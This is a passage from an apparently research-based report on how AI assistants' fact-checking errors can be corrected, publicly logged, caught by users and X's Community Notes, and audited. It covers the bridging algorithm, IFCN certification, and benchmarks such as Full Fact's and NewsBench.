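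Replying to people with large followings makes sense because they can pass the correction on. An assistant's provider usually doesn't know who has posted a screenshot of an answer, so its correction notice should include a short public link that recipients can share. The notice should also state the correct answer first. It could begin: "The footage you asked about on 28 February shows Minab. Our earlier answer, that it showed Peshawar, was wrong."

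### What notices cost in privacy

To send such notices, a provider needs a record of each user's question and the answer they got. It needs the answers because different users may have received different ones, as they did from Grok about Minab, and a correction would confuse someone whose answer was right. The provider also has to recognise the same claim in different words and languages.

A list of everyone who asked about a strike or an arrest is dangerous to keep. A government might demand it to find out who doubts the official account, and hackers might steal it. Many assistants already save signed-in users' conversations, so posting a correction in the saved conversation adds little risk. Keeping new records of people who chose not to have their conversations saved would be much harder to defend.

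One remedy is to let people ask for updates. Poynter (2015) describes a proposal for a "follow" button that would alert readers to changes in a news story. An assistant could offer a similar button for a claim and delete the request after, say, 30 days. This protects privacy well, but people who are confident in a wrong answer have little reason to ask for updates.

Another option is to keep the record of verdicts on the user's own device. The app would save a code on the phone for each verdict the assistant gives. The provider would publish a list of the codes for withdrawn verdicts, and every phone would download the whole list and display a notice if it found a match. The provider would not need to know which phones had matches. However, anyone who seized the phone could still find the codes, and people using a shared computer might get no notice.

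People would also learn to ignore notices if they received too many. A provider could send notices only for errors that might lead someone to accuse a person, flee, or stay somewhere dangerous, and mark less serious errors in the saved conversation.

### A public error log

The fifth step is to keep a public record of wrong answers. No major provider of an AI assistant appears to publish one, though outsiders keep partial records. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents based on news reports, so it can include only the errors that journalists noticed. Its entry *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025) covers false answers that assistants gave after the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk.

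A provider knows much more than an outsider. The table shows what an entry for Grok's Peshawar answer might contain and how much of it an outsider could fill in.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | The footage shows the 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar. |
| Correct verdict | It shows the school in Minab, Iran, after the strike on 28 February 2026. |
| Kind of error | Wrong place and date, and a claim to have matched details that did not match |
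| How it came to light | A user objected to the answer, and a fact-checking site later traced Grok's replies. |
| Model version | Only xAI knows. |
| First and last time Grok gave the answer | Only xAI can establish this across all conversations. |
| Number of people who received it | Only xAI can estimate this. |
| Cause | Only xAI can investigate this fully. |
| Notices sent | Only xAI can confirm this. |
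| Change made to prevent a repeat | Only xAI can describe this. |

Newspapers' printed corrections usually lacked the last items. To record the kind of error, providers could use shared categories such as those in the BBC/EBU toolkit, which accompanies the broadcasters' 2025 study. The toolkit's categories include unverifiable claims about sources, an over-confident tone and refusals to answer legitimate questions. Outsiders could then see whether one product's errors came mainly from search and another's from pictures.

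The log should leave out users' names and the text of their questions. It should also give the total number of verdicts in the same period, because a count of errors means little without it. Otherwise people might think the provider with the longest log is the least accurate, when it might only be the most honest, like the New York Times, which publishes nine corrections a day. A provider takes that risk if it publishes a log when others don't, which may be why none seems to have started.

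### Preventing a repeat

Maier reports that newspapers' error rates fall markedly when reporters recheck their work sentence by sentence and when someone holds them and their editors accountable for mistakes. An assistant's provider can do the rechecking with software by turning each logged error into a test question, adding reworded and translated versions, and running them all before releasing a new model. A test with reworded questions would have shown Google that its liver test removals were incomplete.

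The tests should also cover related facts, or they would miss errors like Grok's statement that Mamdani was not mayor. They should include some true claims that resemble the false ones, so that an assistant can't pass by calling every picture of a fire fake.

Training can help with claims that keep coming back. Morgan Wack and other researchers told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers on the same claims once the articles are in the training data. But they get there only when a provider trains a new model, often months after the event. Until then, the assistant has to find the fact check each time someone asks.

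## Can users catch an assistant's mistakes, alone or together?

Users can report only the mistakes they notice, and they have to judge a verdict by how it reads, what it links to and what they already believe. Several experiments have tested how well people do this. Users of X write and rate corrections in public, which provides evidence of what people can catch as a group.

### What people get when they ask Grok

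Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language requests for fact checks that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity's 57.7 per cent. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 per cent of the time.

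Grok was not necessarily wrong in the other 45.5 per cent of cases, since professional fact-checkers often rated the same post differently. The gap between Grok's 54.5 per cent agreement with fact-checkers and their 64.0 per cent agreement with each other is a fairer measure of how much worse it did. Versions of Grok that the team tested through the developer interface agreed with fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly different from a second fact-checker's. Tests of the developer version may therefore overstate how well Grok performs on X.

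The gap may also be smaller than it looks. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites different figures, apparently from a later version of the study. On 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3 per cent of the time. We can't tell from either sample how Grok performs in the first hours of a crisis, when it has given different users contradictory answers about the same footage.

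Users can check an assistant's answer by asking a second assistant. On posts that both had rated, Grok and Perplexity agreed 52.6 per cent of the time, and in 13.6 per cent of cases one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. At least one of them must be wrong in those cases, so asking both would reveal a mistake in about one post in seven. The user would still have to work out which assistant was wrong, and would not discover mistakes that both made.

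Users often can't check Grok's sources because most of its answers don't identify any. Wack and Warren collected a tenth of the requests that X users sent Grok in January and February 2026 using phrases such as "is this true". They had a language model classify the evidence in Grok's answers. Only 30.4 per cent of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8 per cent offered no evidence.

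Users also get little help from bystanders, even though Grok replies in public. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025. Nearly 80 per cent of the requests were replies in existing threads, where few people see them. Grok's median reply had 44 views and no likes or replies, so a wrong answer will often go unchallenged. In the same sample, 76.8 per cent of users had asked Grok only once. The real share must be lower, because the sample misses some of each person's requests, but many users clearly have too little experience of Grok to know how often it is wrong.

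### Do people believe right verdicts more than wrong ones?

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested this with 705 American adults. They built two assistants on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and answered from a left-leaning viewpoint, and the other did the same with right-leaning sites and a right-leaning viewpoint. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned an assistant about each one, and then rated the headline again. In the first experiment everyone used both assistants, and in the second they chose one.

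The assistants judged 80 to 91 per cent of the headlines correctly, depending on the assistant, the experiment and whether the headline was true. The table shows the average change in trust after each kind of verdict.

| Verdict | Was it right? | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "True" | Yes | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| "True" | No | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| "False" | Yes | −0.78 | −0.85 |
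| "False" | No | −0.96 | −1.02 |

Participants resisted some wrong "true" verdicts. Wrong "true" verdicts raised trust in false headlines much less than correct ones raised trust in true headlines, even though false headlines started with less trust and so had more room to gain. Participants showed no such resistance to wrong "false" verdicts, which lowered trust slightly more than correct ones did, perhaps because true headlines started with more trust to lose.

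Suppose an assistant judges a true headline and always answers "true" or "false". With the changes from the first experiment, its verdicts raise trust on average only if the share that are right, p, satisfies

0.93p > 0.96(1 − p),

which means that p must be above about 51 per cent. If people could spot wrong verdicts and ignore them, even a much worse assistant would do no harm. For true headlines, then, users depend almost entirely on the assistant being right, because their own scrutiny adds very little protection.

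The researchers did not randomly choose which headlines the assistants got wrong, so those headlines may have been unusual. They also had no control group that rated the headlines twice without an assistant, so some of the change in ratings may come from being asked again. But an older experiment with a control group also found that people believed incorrect "false" verdicts.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 40 headlines to 2,159 Americans. Some participants also saw fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web search. It correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It was unsure about 13 of the true headlines and called the other four false. Belief in those four was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who saw its fact checks than in the control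 group.

Overall, ChatGPT's fact checks did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Human fact checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points. Current assistants make far fewer errors on such headlines, so these results no longer show whether AI fact checks help on average. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact checks had in other studies.

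People react less predictably to an uncertain verdict. In the 2024 experiment, belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9 points. In the two 2026 experiments, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines by 0.49 and 0.66 points. It lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points in the first experiment but raised it by 0.19 in the second. An assistant that abstains can therefore still push people towards belief or disbelief, which is another reason for it to explain what evidence is missing.

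Politics mattered less than one might expect. Most liberals chose the left-leaning assistant and most conservatives chose the right-leaning one, but people also changed their minds after hearing from the other side's assistant. As a small exception, He and colleagues found that trust in true headlines far from a participant's own politics rose less when the assistant also seemed politically distant.

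The name of a real product can matter more. In the survey by Renault and colleagues, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact checks they knew Grok had written, but not to those they knew Perplexity had written. The two assistants had agreed with fact-checkers at similar rates, so a difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain the split. People's reliance on a fact check is only weakly related to its accuracy, and depends mainly on the verdict and sometimes on whose assistant gave it.

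### How Community Notes scores a correction

Community Notes, which began as a pilot in 2021, lets X users propose a short note under a misleading post, usually with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X looks for notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other, a method called bridging. A simple vote would instead let the larger political camp decide which notes appear.

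The core of the algorithm predicts the rating that user u will give to note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n.

The terms have these meanings:

- μ is the baseline for all ratings.
- i_u is how generous this user tends to be.
- i_n is how helpful the note seems to people of any viewpoint.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the user and the note, and their product is positive when the two match.

The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings so far. It infers viewpoints from who has agreed with whom, without being told anyone's politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that in practice negative values of f_u correspond to the left and positive ones to the right. When people like a note because it suits their side, the last term accounts for their approval and i_n stays low. X shows the note only if i_n passes a threshold.

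Suppose μ is 0.4, the threshold for i_n is also 0.4, and all raters are equally generous, so i_u is 0. Eight raters are on the left (f_u = −1) and two are on the right (f_u = +1). They rate two notes, and each gets eight "helpful" ratings out of ten.

| | Helpful, left | Helpful, right | f_n | i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | −0.5 | 0.1 | No |
| Note B | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0.125 | 0.475 | Yes |

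For note A, the predicted rating should be 1 on the left and 0 on the right:

0.4 + i_n − f_n = 1

0.4 + i_n + f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives 0.8 + 2i_n = 1, so i_n is 0.1 and f_n is −0.5. The note fails because all its approval comes from one side, while Note B passes with the same 80 per cent approval.

The algorithm also pulls i_n towards zero, which matters most when a note has few ratings. In a simplified version, if n people rate a politically neutral note and their average is d above the baseline, then

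i_n = nd / (n + λ),

where λ sets the strength of the pull. With d = 0.5 and λ = 2, a note with five ratings scores 0.36 and fails, while one with 20 equally good ratings scores 0.45 and passes. This prevents a few early enthusiasts from publishing a note, but it also delays good notes that few people have seen.

Bridging measures agreement rather than truth. The notes that pass do seem accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97 per cent entirely accurate. But an accurate note can fail because one side dislikes it. In simulations for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of genuinely helpful notes. A note saying that an American missile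 had probably hit the school in Minab could have failed in this way in March 2026, when President Trump was blaming Iran.

### Few notes appear, and most appear late

The news site Indicator reports that nearly 1.3 million people have enrolled as Community Notes contributors, but that X never publishes roughly 90 per cent of their notes. Wack and Warren's main sample contains 29,294 original posts that someone had asked Grok to check. Of these, 84.4 per cent had no note of any kind, and only 3.3 per cent had one that X displayed. Where contributors did write a note, the median one came half an hour after the request to Grok.

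Many of those posts did not need correcting, so 3.3 per cent is not a success rate. ISD, which researches extremism and disinformation, studied only false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, so its results give a better idea of coverage. Of the widely shared claims it sampled, 10 per cent got a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. Most of a post's readers see it within hours, so a note that takes two days comes too late for them.

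In the spring of 2025, Bobek and colleagues found that Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to reply, while the first helpful note appeared a median of 21 hours after the post. Someone had already asked Grok about 85.7 per cent of the posts that eventually got a helpful note, so people had an answer that nobody had reviewed before the note appeared.

Contributors also can't use Community Notes to tell people that a doubted post is true. They may write a note saying that a post is "not misleading", but X's rules prevent it from being displayed. Wack and Warren counted 2,981 such notes on the posts people had asked Grok about. Of the posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4 per cent true. When the researchers used Perplexity's judgments of a sample as the reference, the share was 50.2 per cent.

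Verdicts from two assistants aren't enough to establish how many doubted posts are true, and the sample covers all kinds of posts, not just crisis rumours. But if about half are true, a system that can only call posts misleading is useless for about half of the questions people ask. X says it plans to let notes confirm posts eventually. For the genuine footage from Minab, a confirming note would have been more useful than another warning about fakes.

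### Letting AI write the notes

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI systems that propose notes, which human contributors then rate. Li and Bakker ran one from November 2025 to January 2026. Their system used Grok to search the web and X for evidence, and an OpenAI model to decide whether a note was justified and to write it. It wrote no note for about 29 per cent of the posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and for about 7 per cent because there was too little evidence.

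The AI system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 people gave these notes 108,169 ratings. Among politically moderate raters, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than the human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. This advantage shrank towards both political extremes, and more steeply on the right.

X nevertheless displayed only 13 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. The AI system could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first. The median human note had 51 ratings and the median AI note had 22, and having fewer ratings lowered the AI notes' scores. To make a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and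 the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference.

Raters were more likely to praise the AI notes for good sources and less likely to call them biased. But they were more likely to call them unnecessary, often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The system had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which often takes specialised tools to detect. The test shows that AI can write notes that people of different views find helpful, but it did not include an independent check of whether the notes were true.

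*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people can improve what an AI system writes. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. By May, contributors had given 211,850 ratings and suggestions on 19,146 versions of the notes.

Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context. Contributors rated the notes as more helpful after revision, and ratings improved most when someone, especially an active contributor, challenged a draft's main claim. These detailed results come from only 285 revisions, but they are direct evidence that people working together can catch an AI system's mistakes. However, Collaborative Notes were less likely to be displayed than notes written entirely by people or by AI, largely because too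 few people took part.

### Does AI strengthen this check or replace it?

X introduced Grok's public replies in March 2025. According to Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the preceding three months to estimate how Community Notes would have developed without the replies. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings fell significantly below that estimate. Renault and colleagues also found that proposed notes fell substantially, but they caution that their data do not show that Grok caused the fall.

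A three-month trend is weak evidence, since anything else that changed in the spring of 2025 could have contributed. Bobek and colleagues found that how often people asked Grok about a post did not predict whether it later got a helpful note. This doesn't rule out Grok drawing contributors away, because a contributor who stops writing notes altogether affects every post, whether or not anyone asked Grok about it. Grok probably did draw some people away, but nobody has shown how many.

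The loss matters because Grok's verdicts don't always match notes. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, reports that Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21 to 28 per cent of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading. If people write fewer notes, assistants will also have less human checking to draw on. Grok, for example, used a note as evidence against a fake video of the Tel Aviv airport.

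AI writers have more than made up for any fall in the volume of notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 per cent in the year after AI writers arrived. X's own AI writer produced 52 per cent of displayed notes in June 2026. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had only AI notes and 30 per cent had only human notes.

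The team treats the 42 per cent as a sign that AI extends coverage to posts that people would have left alone. But people might have written notes on some of those posts if the AI hadn't, since a contributor who sees a good AI note has no reason to write another. AI does speed up the writing, though every note still has to wait for ratings. Excluding notes it later deleted, X's AI writer was first on 60 per cent of the posts where it and someone else both proposed a note.

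The main constraint is now a shortage of people willing to rate notes. A note effectively needs about ten ratings before X can display it, and more than half of the undecided notes have fewer. Zhou and Hou's results suggest that Grok also drew raters away. If so, AI has increased the number of draft notes while reducing the number of people available to rate them.

AI note-writing has also made the check less independent. In May 2026, Indicator found that eight AI accounts had written 50.3 per cent of all visible notes. Keith Coleman, who runs the programme at X, replied that the growing number of visible AI notes shows that people value them. But X's own AI writer runs on versions of Grok and finds posts partly through users' questions to Grok. If Grok gives a user a wrong answer, a closely related model may write the note meant to correct it. Some human writers also rely on Grok, which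 was cited in 2.6 per cent of human notes in Li and Bakker's test.

Human raters still decide which Community Notes X displays, and this has kept at least one serious error from appearing as an official correction. In October 2025, a proposed note wrongly said that an MSNBC clip of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. X's system never approved the note, but contributors could see the draft, screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz posted the claim before deleting it, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). AI has made Community Notes a better source of corrections, but this depends on enough people with different views reading the drafts critically.

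### Could people rate private answers?

Cameron Martel, who studies misinformation at Johns Hopkins University, suggested to Glauser that social media users could rate AI fact checks. Grok's replies on X are already public, and Indicator has used them to build a tracker of the posts people most often ask about. Most conversations with assistants are private, so outsiders can't rate the answers.

When many people ask about the same claim, a provider could publish a page with the claim, its assistant's current verdict, the evidence and the time, but no names or conversations. People could rate the verdict and propose corrections, and the assistant could show the result to everyone who asked about the claim. The provider should wait until a minimum number of people have asked, since a page about a rumour known to only three people could identify them.

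Users could not rate every answer an assistant gives. Wack and Warren collected a tenth of the requests made over two months, and their sample includes 30,390 answers from Grok about original posts, which implies about 304,000 such answers in total. Ten ratings for each would take about 1.5 million ratings a month. Community Notes contributors have averaged about 3.5 million a month since 2021, so rating one assistant's replies to a few set phrases would take more than two-fifths of that effort. Raters would have to focus on claims that many people ask about or that could lead to serious harm.

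The provider could also invite a small, varied panel instead of waiting for volunteers. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites research that found small, diverse groups identify misinformation about as precisely as professional fact-checkers. An organised group would find it harder to flood a panel with ratings, but someone other than the provider should choose the members. The panel should be able to confirm verdicts as well as reject them, or it would repeat the gap in Community Notes.

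Ratings can't replace missing evidence, and raters who have read the same report are not independent. The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past disagreements, which on X mostly follow American politics. Agreement between Republicans and Democrats is a poor substitute for agreement between Iranians and Israelis. Raters would do better with narrow questions, such as whether the cited page supports the answer. People who disagree about who hit the school in Minab could still compare the building in the footage with the one on the map.

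## Who should audit an assistant, and what can fact-checking networks teach?

Users notice few of an assistant's mistakes, and volunteers on X mostly see posts that someone has already flagged. An audit is more systematic because a party that doesn't control the assistant asks it many questions, using a stated method, and counts the failures. But most readers can't check an audit either, so they need a reason to believe the auditor. Fact-checkers have faced this problem for two decades, because when they report that a politician has said something false, the politician's supporters ask who checks the fact-checkers' work.

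### How fact-checkers came to certify each other

The checkers at Time and The New Yorker examined their own magazines' articles before publication, whereas political fact-checkers examine what other people have already said in public. Brooks Jackson, a former CNN reporter, started FactCheck.org at the University of Pennsylvania in 2003. A Florida newspaper, the St. Petersburg Times, launched PolitiFact in 2007.

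Organisations in other countries also took up fact-checking, and any party or government could call its own website a fact-checker. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) began in 2015 at the Poynter Institute, an American non-profit that trains journalists. IFCN's *Commit to Transparency* justifies common standards on the grounds that unsourced or biased fact-checking can increase distrust of the media and of experts. The network launched a Code of Principles in September 2016, and Poynter reports that the number of verified signatories later grew from 35 to 81. Facebook used the list of signatories to choose which fact-checkers to pay as partners.

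European fact-checkers have since formed a second network, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN). According to EFCSN's *GlobalFact 2026 registration*, the network has more than 60 verified members, who commit to standards of independence, transparency and journalistic quality. Its code seems stricter than the IFCN's in some respects. The Spanish organisation Maldita.es had gone through the IFCN's assessment every year since 2018, but still changed its methods, policies and procedures to comply with the European code.

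### How the Code works

IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* sets out five commitments and the criteria under each. These are some of the more demanding criteria:

- **Non-partisanship and fairness:** judge equivalent claims by the same standard of evidence, whoever made them.
- **Sources:** give enough detail for readers to repeat the check, and normally use more than one named source for each key element.
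- **Funding and organisation:** name every source that supplies 5 per cent or more of revenue.
- **Methodology:** present the evidence for a claim as well as the evidence against it, and try to contact whoever made it.
- **Corrections:** try to ensure that people who saw the original also see the corrected version.

To become a signatory to the International Fact-Checking Network's (IFCN) Code of Principles, an applicant must be a legally registered organisation that regularly publishes fact checks. It can take government money, but no state, party or politician may control its editorial work. Independent assessors evaluate the applicant against 31 criteria, and the IFCN's advisory board reviews their assessment to keep decisions consistent. Signatories must be reassessed each year. When the network revised the Code for 2020, it also planned to have assessors examine a random sample of each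 organisation's fact checks, which would make it harder to pass by submitting only the best ones.

Readers can report a breach to the IFCN between assessments, and each signatory must tell them so. Some complaints are part of coordinated harassment, so the network has tightened the system to filter out frivolous ones and send credible ones straight to the assessors, according to *As threats grow, fact checkers double down on standards, IFCN report finds*.

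None of the Code's published criteria sets a minimum accuracy. The Code certifies that an organisation works in a way that lets other people find its errors. It also doesn't require equal numbers of checks on each side. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who led the revision, argued that rival parties rarely make the same number of claims worth checking, so an equal count would create a false balance. An auditor of AI assistants also needs to recognise that an assistant that rejects more claims from one party isn't necessarily biased.

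In August 2023 Meta, Facebook's owner, suspended RMIT FactLab, an Australian university's fact-checking unit, from its programme. The unit's IFCN certification had expired the previous December, but Meta acted only after Sky News Australia pointed this out and accused the unit of bias before a national referendum. The IFCN itself can only remove an organisation from its list, but the lapse led to a suspension because Meta had made certification a condition of its partnership.

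The network also has conflicts of interest. Poynter houses the IFCN and owns PolitiFact, one of the organisations the IFCN certifies. The IFCN's Global Fact Check Fund had also awarded nearly $6 million in grants to 134 organisations by mid-2025. Outside assessors reduce these conflicts but do not remove them.

The IFCN planned a full review of the Code for 2025 and 2026, partly to consider generative AI. No revised version seems to have appeared, and the published criteria don't mention AI. A fact-checker that lets an assistant draft its articles therefore has only general duties under the Code, such as publishing its methodology.

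### Do fact-checkers agree with each other?

Certification would be worth little if fact-checkers' verdicts were arbitrary. *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), by the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler, argues that many of them are. Fact-checkers don't take a systematic sample of statements, so their ratings can't show which party lies more. A rating can also depend on whether they split one statement into several claims or combine several into one. And they rate predictions and claims about causes, which the evidence may be unable to settle.

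Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler had generalised from poorly chosen examples. She pointed to the consistency between fact-checkers who had examined the same claims. This is good evidence that their verdicts aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are unbiased, because fact-checkers who read the same sources or share a political outlook may agree by making the same mistakes.

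Later studies found that agreement depends on the claim. Chloe Lim's *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker. The two rarely examined the same statement. When they did, they usually agreed about outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but often disagreed about statements in the middle of the scale. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023), by Sian Lee and colleagues, compared PolitiFact's and Snopes's ratings of 749 matching claims and found only one real conflict after allowing for differences in the rating scales.

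Agreement was lower on posts from X, at 64 per cent, which suggests that matching is harder when the claims are whatever people happen to ask about. An auditor should therefore publish how often its human judges agree, and should not count an assistant as clearly wrong for disagreeing with one judge on a borderline claim.

The choice of claims also matters more for an audit's score than for a single verdict. A badly chosen set makes the percentage at the top of the audit misleading even if every fact check is correct, and that percentage is what most people remember.

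### The cost of depending on platforms

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users, as on X. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Many of them had relied on Meta's money, and the Code could not require Meta to keep funding them.

The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations in 71 countries, found that 62 per cent had gained audience in 2025. But finances weakened, and organisations cut staff and relied more on grants. According to Jacobson's PolitiFact article *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (2026), the network's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, told its June 2026 conference that AI-generated summaries and monopolistic platforms were eroding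 fact-checkers' business models. The article also cites a Duke Reporters' Lab census that found fact-checking projects in 116 countries. Only ten projects opened in 2025, and three times as many closed. Holan asked the technology platforms that had stayed away to rejoin the effort, according to VERA Files' *GlobalFact 2026 truth carries on as fact checkers worldwide endure* (2026).

AI assistants depend on fact-checking organisations. Several wrong answers in Full Fact's trial improved only after the charity published an article, so fewer fact-checkers would mean fewer such improvements. Auditors who rely on the companies they test would be vulnerable in the same way as the fact-checkers who relied on Meta.

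Openness can also give critics material to use against an organisation. EFCSN's *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026) defends the network's Albanian member Faktoje, which still works with Meta, after media outlets used the financial statements it publishes voluntarily to cast doubt on its independence. An AI company that published its errors could expect similar treatment from rivals. If every company had to publish the same information, critics could at least compare the companies.

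### Would an assistant qualify?

The five commitments were written for organisations that publish articles, but most of them make sense for an assistant.

| Commitment | Status | What this means for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Non-partisanship and fairness | Could be met | Auditors can ask the same question about rival parties and compare the answers. The rule about choosing claims does not fit, because users choose the questions. |
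| Sources | Partly met | Most assistants list pages, but readers often can't repeat the check from them. |
| Funding and organisation | Partly met | The owners are known. Companies could also list the publishers they pay and the people who set the rules for answers. |
| Methodology | Could be met | Companies could explain when an assistant searches and how it chooses sources. Contacting the person who made the claim does not fit most assistants. |
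| Corrections | Could be met | No major provider appears to publish an error log or notify users of wrong verdicts. |

The yearly assessment used by fact-checking networks fits assistants less well. An assessor can read a fair sample of a fact-checker's articles, and those articles will be the same next month. An assistant gives different answers to different people, and its developer may replace the model several times before the next assessment. Certification could cover the developer's rules on sources and corrections, but the assistant's answers need frequent testing.

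The Journalism Trust Initiative, a standard developed under Reporters Without Borders, has the same strength and limit. Accredited certifiers examine whether a news organisation discloses its owners and revenue, separates sponsored content from journalism, corrects errors and handles automated content responsibly. An assistant could use the certificate as one sign that a source has good procedures, but not as proof that a particular report is true.

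### Full Fact asks every day

Full Fact, one of the fact-checkers the Code was written for, now runs its own test of AI assistants. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, it promises to make the test auditable and publish the results in full. Its staff ask leading assistants the same questions every day and judge the answers on five qualities: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The last covers balance on democratic questions and whether an answer amplifies misinformation.

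The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* puts the number of models tested at five. People, not software, marked the models' repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact publishes the questions and its own benchmark answers, so outsiders can dispute both.

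The models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehood behind some of the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented outdated information as current, or described a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied throughout the UK. In a few cases a model gave clearly inconsistent answers, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

Full Fact calls this a confidence problem, and the title explains why it matters. Someone who asks on Sunday gets a wrong answer stated as current fact, with no sign that Monday's will be different. A test that asks each question once will usually miss such an error. If an assistant gets a question wrong on a share q of days, and each day is independent, the chance of seeing at least one error in k days is

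1 − (1 − q)^k.

A single test has a 10 per cent chance of catching an error that appears one day in ten. Testing daily for ten days raises the chance to 65 per cent, and testing daily for ten weeks raises it to more than 99 per cent.

Daily testing doesn't solve the problem of breaking news, because Full Fact needs a benchmark answer to mark against, and nobody can write one that names the culprit in the first hour after an explosion. An auditor could collect claims as they spread, question the assistants at once, save the replies and mark them weeks later. Whoever marks them would need a record of the evidence available when the assistants replied.

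### How NewsBench failed 90 per cent of election answers

Forum AI's test, NewsBench, is much larger. *Introducing NewsBench* reports that the company put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and judged 12,542 answers. The company found a material flaw in 90 per cent of answers about the US midterm elections. An answer counted as flawed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one side, or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet.

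*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) explains how Forum AI made these judgments. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals drew up the standards. Specialists then labelled about 2,500 examples, and the company adjusted AI judges until their labels resembled the specialists'. Forum AI describes the 12,542 answers as "expert-judged", but the AI judges applied the standards to them.

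The team measured agreement between the human experts with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is how often they disagreed and D_e is how often they would have disagreed by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Check | What counts as a failure | Experts' agreement (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | At least one false verifiable claim | 0.39 |
| Neutrality | Favouring a partisan position, under rules for that type of question | 0.72 |
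| State-controlled sources | Citing at least one such outlet | 0.69 |

An alpha of 0.39 is low, but alpha measures agreement beyond chance, not the share of claims on which the experts agreed. The researchers chose the test claims so that about a fifth were false. If the experts also labelled a fifth false, they would disagree by chance on 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of claims, and an alpha of 0.39 would correspond to disagreement on about 20 per cent. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to read a claim, such as the claim that "most states" had openly criticised the UN Security Council.

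One false claim fails a whole answer, which makes long answers more likely to fail.

| Model | Answers with a false claim | Claims per answer | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

Grok's claims were right slightly more often than Claude's, but more of its answers failed, probably because it made more claims per answer. If a share e of claims is false and errors occur at random, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. For Claude this gives 53 per cent. The real figure is lower because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

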